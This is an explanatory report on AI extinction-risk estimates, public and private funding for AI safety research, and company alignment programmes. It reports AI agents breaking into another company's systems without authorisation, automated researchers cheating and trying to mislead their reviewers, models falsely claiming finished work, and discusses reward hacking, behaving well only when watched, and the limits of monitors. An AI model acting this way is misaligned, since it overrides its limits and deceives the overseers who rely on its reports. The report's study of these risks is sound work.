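Jones's 1 percent and Ord's 10 percent are personal judgements, and the usual support for them is a survey of people who publish AI research. The organisation AI Impacts has run it several times, and 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

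These answers are hard to use directly in Jones's formula. The question had no deadline, while the model uses the risk over the next ten years or so. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.5 percent per decade, half the baseline. The question also included futures in which people survive without power, and a price for deaths doesn't cover those.

Critics have also attacked the survey itself. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on an earlier edition, acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on AI researchers' answers to a previous one. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort such estimates, including overconfidence and the habit of judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind. He also quotes two critics of the survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that people already committed to the idea of existential risk funded,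 worded and analysed it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, says that many questions are written from the pessimists' point of view. In October 2025, AI Impacts replied to complaints about its methods (*FAQ*). It was then still preparing the results of its 2024 edition, so people still cited the 2023 figures.

Forecasters with a record of accuracy have tended to give lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 percent per decade. At that level of risk, optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero, even without the correction, and $10 billion of research would have to remove about 3 percent of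 the risk to pay for itself. However, skill at predicting elections and wars a year or two ahead may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk, from under 0.01 percent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the 2013 survey of proposals. Some people on the list are estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of a lasting loss of control. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Estimates also depend a great deal on who answers. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times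 the researchers' mean on a similar question.

Several newer surveys have produced alarming numbers, but they cover much smaller events, so they can't stand in for the 1 percent in Jones's formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent, though a single plane crash could meet that threshold. In an MIT study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. These findings are still reasons to spend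 money on AI safety in general.

Opinion among AI researchers may also have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, and someone could hold it because of job losses or cyberattacks rather than superintelligence.

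### The case that the risk is far lower

The best-developed argument that these figures are much too high is the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but companies then have to build products with it, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor think this takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because people demand proof that a system is reliable before they depend on it.

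Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can still lack the authority to move money or run a power station, and people decide whether to grant it. They expect the owners of such systems to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would have failed at lesser tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

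However, a system that hid a bad goal would do well at the lesser tasks. The argument also assumes that people will decide how much access AI gets. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another AI company's systems during a test, without authorisation. People noticed and contained the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents' permissions had not prevented it.

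Their objection to the arithmetic is harder to answer. Cost-benefit analysis works for car accidents because the probabilities come from data. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases or accepted theory from which to calculate a probability, and they consider experts' estimates too unreliable to guide policy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove wrong. In the same article, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains why a lethal virus is much harder to make than to design.

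Governments can't afford to spend billions on every imaginable catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's figures show when spending on AI risk would stop being worthwhile. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 1 in 10,000, research costing $10 billion would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk to be worth the money, which is a lot to expect. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the research wouldn't be worth the money even if it eliminated the risk. A sceptic who rejects spending on this scale must therefore be confident either that the risk is extremely small or that the research won't help. Many sceptics hold the second view, and because evidence on effectiveness is missing, they are as free as Jones to make their own assumptions about it.

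Narayanan and Kapoor support public funding for research that reduces the uncertainty, such as studies of how people actually misuse AI, and for defences that would be useful whichever side is right.

### What the money should buy

The value of avoiding extinction, however high, sets only the most that a government should pay for a given reduction in the risk. It doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk by that much. A person with an incurable disease may be willing to give everything for a cure, but that doesn't make an untested treatment worth buying. Even if the reduction is possible, research may not be the cheapest way to achieve it.

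The 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up in the pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, was mostly business lost because people stayed at home. Research on vaccines cost a small fraction of that. If AI is like the pandemic, the closest equivalent to that lost business is forgoing some of the profit and convenience of more powerful AI. Advocates of a halt can therefore use Jones's reasoning at least as well as advocates of research grants can. Jones assumes that development will go ahead and considers only how much to spend on making it safer, so the paper doesn't compare a halt with research grants.

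Lashkari doubts that a government can choose a safety budget without also influencing how fast AI develops, because most of the proposals for reducing the risk would affect that speed. Slowing down has harms that wouldn't appear in a research budget. If AI would otherwise have helped doctors cure diseases, some people will die who could have lived. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks might be worth taking for benefits of that kind. Jones mentions a tax on AI chips as one possible policy, which could slow development a little and pay for research.

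Chevalier points out that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined than the technology for asteroid defence. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, engineers know roughly how hard to hit it and can check afterwards whether it moved. A government can't simply buy an alignment method that will work on a superintelligence, as it could buy another spacecraft, so more funding might produce more papers without reducing the risk.

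Even so, some research is worth funding because it would reduce the uncertainty about everything else. Lashkari suggests a model in which people learn about the danger and adjust their spending each year, instead of choosing one amount for the whole decade. In such a model, a government has reason to start with sums far below Jones's, if only to find out what a billion dollars of research can do. If the work succeeded, a larger budget would be easier to defend, and a failure would be informative too, as Fox argues.

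## What do governments fund now?

Governments fund some research on keeping control of advanced AI, but far less than Shulman and Thornley or Jones would recommend. The clearest examples are in Britain, which has a fund for alignment research and a larger programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious projects that may well fail. Canada and the US fund broader work on AI safety and security that includes loss of control, but it is hard to tell how much of the money goes to that subject.

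### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 AISI opened the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers outside government. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) called it a global fund of over £15 million. AISI runs the fund, and its first financial backers included ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

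AISI announced the first grants in February 2026. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

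About one application in 13 succeeded. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. At the average grant size, funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them may not have merited funding, but AISI could probably have spent much more without funding proposals it had rejected at the first stage.

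Public money covers only part of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. UK AISI names the other backers but doesn't say how much each gave, so the public share is unknown. It is at most about £21 million, and probably well below that, because several other companies and charities also contributed.

The economic argument for public funding makes it slightly surprising that a company would pay into a fund like this, because the company has little control over what the researchers find. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that no single organisation can make sure AGI is safe, and that it wants to support ideas from outside the big laboratories. The sum is also small for OpenAI, but because a government body runs the competition, some of the money can go to work that might count against OpenAI's products.

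### What the grants study

UK AISI asked applicants to work on either of two problems described in its *Our priority research areas*. The first, which researchers call AI control, is how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if alignment has failed and the system tries to do them. The second is how to design systems that don't try. Both problems concern systems acting against people's wishes, so it is fair to count the whole fund as research on loss of control.

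Some of the projects come from well outside computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with their own interests and private information to behave as the designer wants. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by lying about what the object is worth to them, so the auctioneer learns the truth without having to trust anyone. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to design similar rules for AI systems already in use. They are also studying what a system should be allowed to remember. Developers can build a system that forgets a conversation, which gives them ways of shaping its behaviour that employers don't have with workers.

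Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the training process. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, step by step, until the model does well on its examples. Very different sets of numbers can do equally well, and it is hard to predict which one training will settle on. That is how the game agent came to collect keys instead of opening chests. Silverstein helped develop a method of adjusting the numbers, called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test the method on larger models and explore whether researchers can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

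LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a grant for a system meant to assess claims about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board.

Four of the projects are Canadian, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is paying for them. Each gets C$165,000 for a year, with the possibility of a second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, which Brooks (2026) wrote for CIFAR.

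One of these projects, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if millions of people use the model, it would still fail every day. Jiang plans to adapt existing statistical methods for estimating the chance of rare events, which researchers seldom use on language models.

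Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether further training reliably corrects a model that has begun to misbehave after release. Some models learn to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and a model could also learn to behave well only while someone is watching, so retraining might teach the model to hide the fault instead of removing it. Kong's results could show that developers need a more fundamental safeguard.

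Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on what AI agents will do when they work together. The attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents in July 2026 has made that problem look less theoretical. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will train models on simulated data from particle physics. Because the data is simulated, the researchers know the true quantities behind it and can check whether a model has learned them.

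Kahn's project is basic science about how models learn, and any benefit for controlling a superintelligence would be indirect. Jin's guarantees might apply to systems much more capable than today's, if their assumptions still hold. So even a fund devoted entirely to loss of control can pay for a lot of work that may or may not help with it. That seems reasonable for a fund supporting 60 small projects in a young field.

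### A second round that did not open

In February, the UK government said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, a notice on the fund's website said that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, and neither AISI nor its partners appear to have explained the change elsewhere.

A lack of money may be part of the reason. The same page puts the first round's awards at over £27 million, which was the whole fund, so another round would have needed new contributions. This is only a guess, and AISI may instead have decided that a different kind of grant would work better. It is still unclear how large the other grants will be or whether they will be for alignment, so an academic who planned to apply in the summer can't rely on them to hire anyone.

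### The rest of Britain's spending

The Alignment Project is a small part of what AISI does. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who test the most capable models and do their own research. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of its US counterpart, CAISI. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, so AISI's budget would be a little under $60 million, or roughly £45 million. This budget covers tests for misuse, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, as well as work on alignment and control. The share that goes to loss of control is unknown.

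UK AISI's *Grants* describes two other AISI grant schemes. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on what could go wrong as banks, hospitals and power grids come to rely on AI. Most of this is general safety research, judged by whether the results should hold for systems more capable than their overseers.

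ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, is the biggest single item. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives its budget as £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's budget even after the new backers joined. Safeguarded AI looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits, so most of it can reasonably count as research on loss of control. The two programmes total £86 million, or about $115 million, over several years.

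### Canada

Canada's money is easier to follow because most of it passes through CIFAR. The government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run the research programme of the Canadian CAISI. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of this to 12 projects in 2025, the programme's first year.

The programme covers risks ranging from algorithmic bias, deepfakes and cybersecurity to the loss of human control over autonomous systems. The projects that Davidson singles out are sensible ones for a government to fund, but they address the more immediate risks and have little to do with superintelligence. One is building a tool to help civil society groups spot organised disinformation. Another looks at the risks of companion chatbots to vulnerable people, and a third measured how reliable 11 leading models are.

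The C$1 million that CIFAR committed to the Alignment Project is the part of the C$27 million that most clearly concerns loss of control. It is less than 4 percent of the total, though some of the rest may also go to the subject in later years.

### The United States

US CAISI, the main federal office for testing advanced AI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency best known for precise measurement. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The explanatory text that came with the law set aside "no less than" $55 million of this for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that for US CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's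 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its funding did not grow over three years in which models improved greatly.

The White House has requested $28.0 million for US CAISI in 2027, up from its current budget of $11.0 million, according to the June presentation *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). However, the administration wants to cut NIST as a whole. Leaving aside projects that individual members of Congress had added, the agency's budget would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million. More than half of that cut would come from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers.

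Little of the extra $17 million seems meant for research on loss of control. Gates and Szakal list the centre's tasks as testing for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, analysing advanced Chinese models and assessing how fast AI is progressing. The stated aims are American innovation and dominance over foreign competitors. Some of this work could still help. A system must be good at hacking before it can escape from a company's servers, so a test of hacking ability is also a rough test of whether it could escape. US CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. But the budget has no separate figure for research on loss of control, so the amount it will receive is unknown.

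None of the 2027 figures is final. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its proposal in mid-November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, supports AI research at NIST in general terms and recommends $81.06 billion for the whole bill, which also funds the FBI and NASA. At that point the committee's chair had not announced a meeting to debate the bills, and the government was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

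A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write US CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

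Obernolte raised the figure again in July, the week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have backed the $100 million. Despite this agreement between the parties, neither the bill nor any of the related AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte was talking of combining them for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

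One of the related bills would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This scheme, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics access to computers and data that they couldn't otherwise afford. It would help university researchers study safety on larger models, but would help researchers trying to make models more capable just as much.

Other agencies could do much more. NSF has a budget of $8.8 billion for 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, and spends over $700 million a year on AI. In 2023 it opened a grant programme on safe machine learning with help from Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on making AI systems hard to fool. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with NSF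 and US CAISI, but the plan had no budget attached. How much NSF and DARPA now spend on research on loss of control is unknown.

### Other governments

Japan, Singapore and Australia each have an AI safety institute. Australia's institute also contributes an unspecified amount to the Alignment Project. The European Union has an AI Office, which enforces its AI law and needs ways to test the most capable models. State-backed laboratories in China publish research on safety. The comparison below leaves out these governments' own spending, so it understates what governments spend worldwide. China is the most important omission because, apart from the US, it is the country most likely to build superintelligence.

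### What donors and companies add

Private donors still provide a large share of the field's funding. Transformer, a publication funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, found that the foundation spent about $12 million on technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024. The UK government's first £15 million (about $20 million) was a significant addition by that standard.

FAR.AI, a non-profit with about 15 researchers at the start of 2026, received over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about three times what Congress gave US CAISI for 2026, though the commitments may cover more than one year. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several other funders, and will let the group double its research staff. The group works on subjects including deception and safety cases, and also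 runs workshops and fellowships.

There is no reliable total for what philanthropies or AI companies spend on safety research. A company could count only its alignment team's salaries, or it could include all the computing power used to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, which would give a much higher number. Fox's figure of under $400 million a year for alignment worldwide is nearly two years old. The $100 million it includes for government safety institutes still looks about right, since AISI and US CAISI together come to about $70 million.

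### Spending on AI capability

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its plan to use AI across the sciences. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will pay for grants, datasets and research facilities. The money will come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal science funding is set to fall. Some of it may therefore be money that scientists would have received anyway for other work.

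The Pentagon spends more on AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts with AI in their descriptions, signed between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion to them, and they could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, of which 98.9 percent is for defence. The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Appropriators in both chambers have objected to how the administration wants to fund it.

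For the private sector, Denford and colleagues cite a projection that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, up from $1.75 trillion the year before.

| Programme | Amount | Year or period | Part for loss of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | Awarded in 2026 | All | UK AISI |
| UK, ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Most | Transformer |
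| UK, AISI's whole budget | About £45 million a year (inferred) | 2026 | Unknown | Transformer |
| Canada, CIFAR programme | C$27 million, of which C$2.4 million awarded in 2025 | Several years from 2025 | At least C$1 million | Davidson, Brooks |
| US, NIST's work on AI | At least $55 million, including US CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Unknown | Federal Budget IQ |
| US CAISI | $11 million; $28 million requested | Fiscal 2026; 2027 | Unknown | Gates and Szakal |
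| US, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, not yet law | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Unknown | Roll Call |
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment | About $12 million | 2024 | Most | Transformer |
| FAR.AI, from several funders | Over $30 million | Committed in 2025 | Unknown | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| AI companies' own safety research | Unknown | 2026 | Unknown | |
| *Yardstick:* Genesis Mission | $5 billion | Pledged in 2026 | Not its purpose | Scientific American |
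| *Yardstick:* all AI spending worldwide | $2.52 trillion | 2026, projected | Not its purpose | Denford and colleagues |

The Genesis Mission alone is more than 40 times as large as the two British programmes combined. But these comparisons include spending on much more than the race to superintelligence. An astronomer who uses AI to sort images of galaxies isn't making anyone less safe, and most of the $2.52 trillion will go on ordinary business uses of AI. Safety research also needn't cost as much as the thing it is meant to make safe, just as crash tests cost far less than cars.

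Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI, at most $1 billion a year from the US government, is a more useful comparison because they based it on what the research might achieve. The two British programmes will spend about a ninth of that annual figure over their whole lives. If Congress gave US CAISI the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants, and the centre spent all of it on loss of control, US spending would reach a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's figure.

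## What are the AI companies' safety programmes trying to do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take roughly the same approach to safety. They train each model to behave well, then test it and examine its internal workings for signs that the training failed. They hope that models they trust can help align later, more capable ones. They also work on containment, which limits the damage a model can do if its training has failed.

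*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, even on work that its human judges can't fully check. One way to help the judges is a debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and the judge only has to decide which copy has the better argument. The second is for cases where the first fails. The company treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, and other AI systems monitor the model and report anything suspicious to a person.

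The paper is a research agenda, and much of the research is still to be done. It assumes that AI won't suddenly become far more capable without a matching increase in computing power and research effort. If that is right, a safeguard that works on one model has a fair chance of working on the next. The assumption doesn't guarantee much time between models, because AI systems might supply the extra research effort themselves.

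### Using AI to align AI

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do the research that makes AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by four AISI staff, describes it as a loop.

1. People check, as well as they can, that the current model isn't covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Many copies of that model work with human researchers on ways to align the next one. They write code, run experiments and design tests.
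3. Together they combine the results into an estimate of how likely it is that the next model has no hidden aim.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts the next model to work, and one of its jobs is to help align the model after that.

People do most of the judging in the first rounds and less in each later one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to do the work of aligning it. But an error in one round can spoil all the later ones. If the researchers have a 95 percent chance of judging the next model correctly in any round, their chance of getting ten rounds in a row right is only about 60 percent.

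In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to pursue this idea, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it for much of the work. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

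The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, dealt with the problem of human judges who know less than the system they are judging. No superintelligence was available to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superintelligence. The small model, which was about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, labelled a set of examples and made many mistakes. The researchers then trained GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had simply learned to reproduce the labels, mistakes included, it would have performed as badly as the small model.

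It did better than that. The researchers measured how far GPT-4 got from the small model's score towards the score it would reach if trained on correct labels. If those scores were 60 and 90 percent, a score of 80 percent would recover two-thirds of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to favour its own answers over its teacher's where they disagreed. The method worked much less well for learning which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar subjects, so the weak teacher may mostly have drawn out what it had already learned, whereas a superintelligence might have to be trained on questions that no human has answered.

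Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sources told Fortune magazine that month that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. This is what one would expect from the economic argument for public funding.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc

A month after leaving, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc (SSI). Its website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it originally aimed to avoid the pressure to release products along the way. According to Singh, investors valued SSI at $32 billion before Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested another $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

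It is not publicly known how SSI would make a superintelligence safe. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon show a product after all. A Hebrew article in the same newspaper, Gilad's *An investment from Nvidia and a launch date* (2026), describes a system meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user as they use it. These are improvements in capability, though the system may also have safety features that the article doesn't mention.

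### Anthropic's automated researchers

Leike moved to Anthropic, which has taken the idea of an automated researcher further. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents worked on the same problem as the Superalignment experiment, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers. A larger study followed in August.

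*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could train faults out of other models. The paper covered ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
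| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group decide what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
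| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its reasoning to fit them. A monitoring program, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about half an hour on one chip to train a small model. A separate program scored the result, which all five agents could read before trying again.

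Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one. If a model is honest 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap. They used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores so that a method got zero if it failed to improve the model's result on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

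The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had on average 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to write a method for one of seven failures, and the study's team then carried it out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

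The most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six human researchers closed 20 percent, but these numbers aren't really comparable. The human figure is the average of single attempts by people who never saw a result. The agents' figure is an average over several runs, each of which kept the best of many attempts, more than 150 in one run. People would probably also improve on their first ideas if they could make 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues also say this isn't a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what they find.

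More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems with a clear score, experienced researchers may have less to contribute than one would expect.

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of the step the whole loop depends on. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the gap, against 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet had been working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final result, and the usual training has to deal with much more than ten failures. The two models were also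 almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, so the result is little evidence of how well a model could supervise a far more capable one.

The monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted a method it had already tried, to see if it would score better by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reports came from a cheating attempt. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the monitors might have missed a more determined cheat.

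### Where a person still has to judge

Chen and colleagues chose failures that other researchers had already turned into tests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research isn't like that. They distinguish between crisp tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a model that doesn't exist yet. Experts can agree on whether the answer to a crisp task is right, but they often can't for a fuzzy one.

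Two fuzzy tasks worry them most. One is deciding whether a test measures what people care about. Nobody can give a dangerous system real power to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as questions about honesty or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to decide how far to trust them. A model can do well on every test of deception and still deceive people in situations that nobody thought to test.

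The other is combining the evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten have the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. Each result would be correct on its own, but an assessment that treated them as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of a dangerous model passing them all. Copies of one model are likely to have similar blind spots, and in Anthropic's study the agents and their monitors came from the same model.

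Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system's mistakes could be harder to catch than a human researcher's. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognise the test from the file name. Current models also sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases.

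In most sciences, people eventually discover such errors when they build on a wrong result and it doesn't work. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that an ether carried light waves, and their mistake did no great harm. But an alignment researcher who wrongly decides that a superintelligence is safe may not get to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, though neither is ready. Researchers could train agents on problems that people can check and hope the skill carries over to problems that people can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make, which is the aim of debate. The companies can reply that human researchers face the same difficulties and work more slowly, and that safety research has to keep pace with AI somehow. But Chen and colleagues warn that even automated safety research may not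 keep pace. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and those will take much longer to study.

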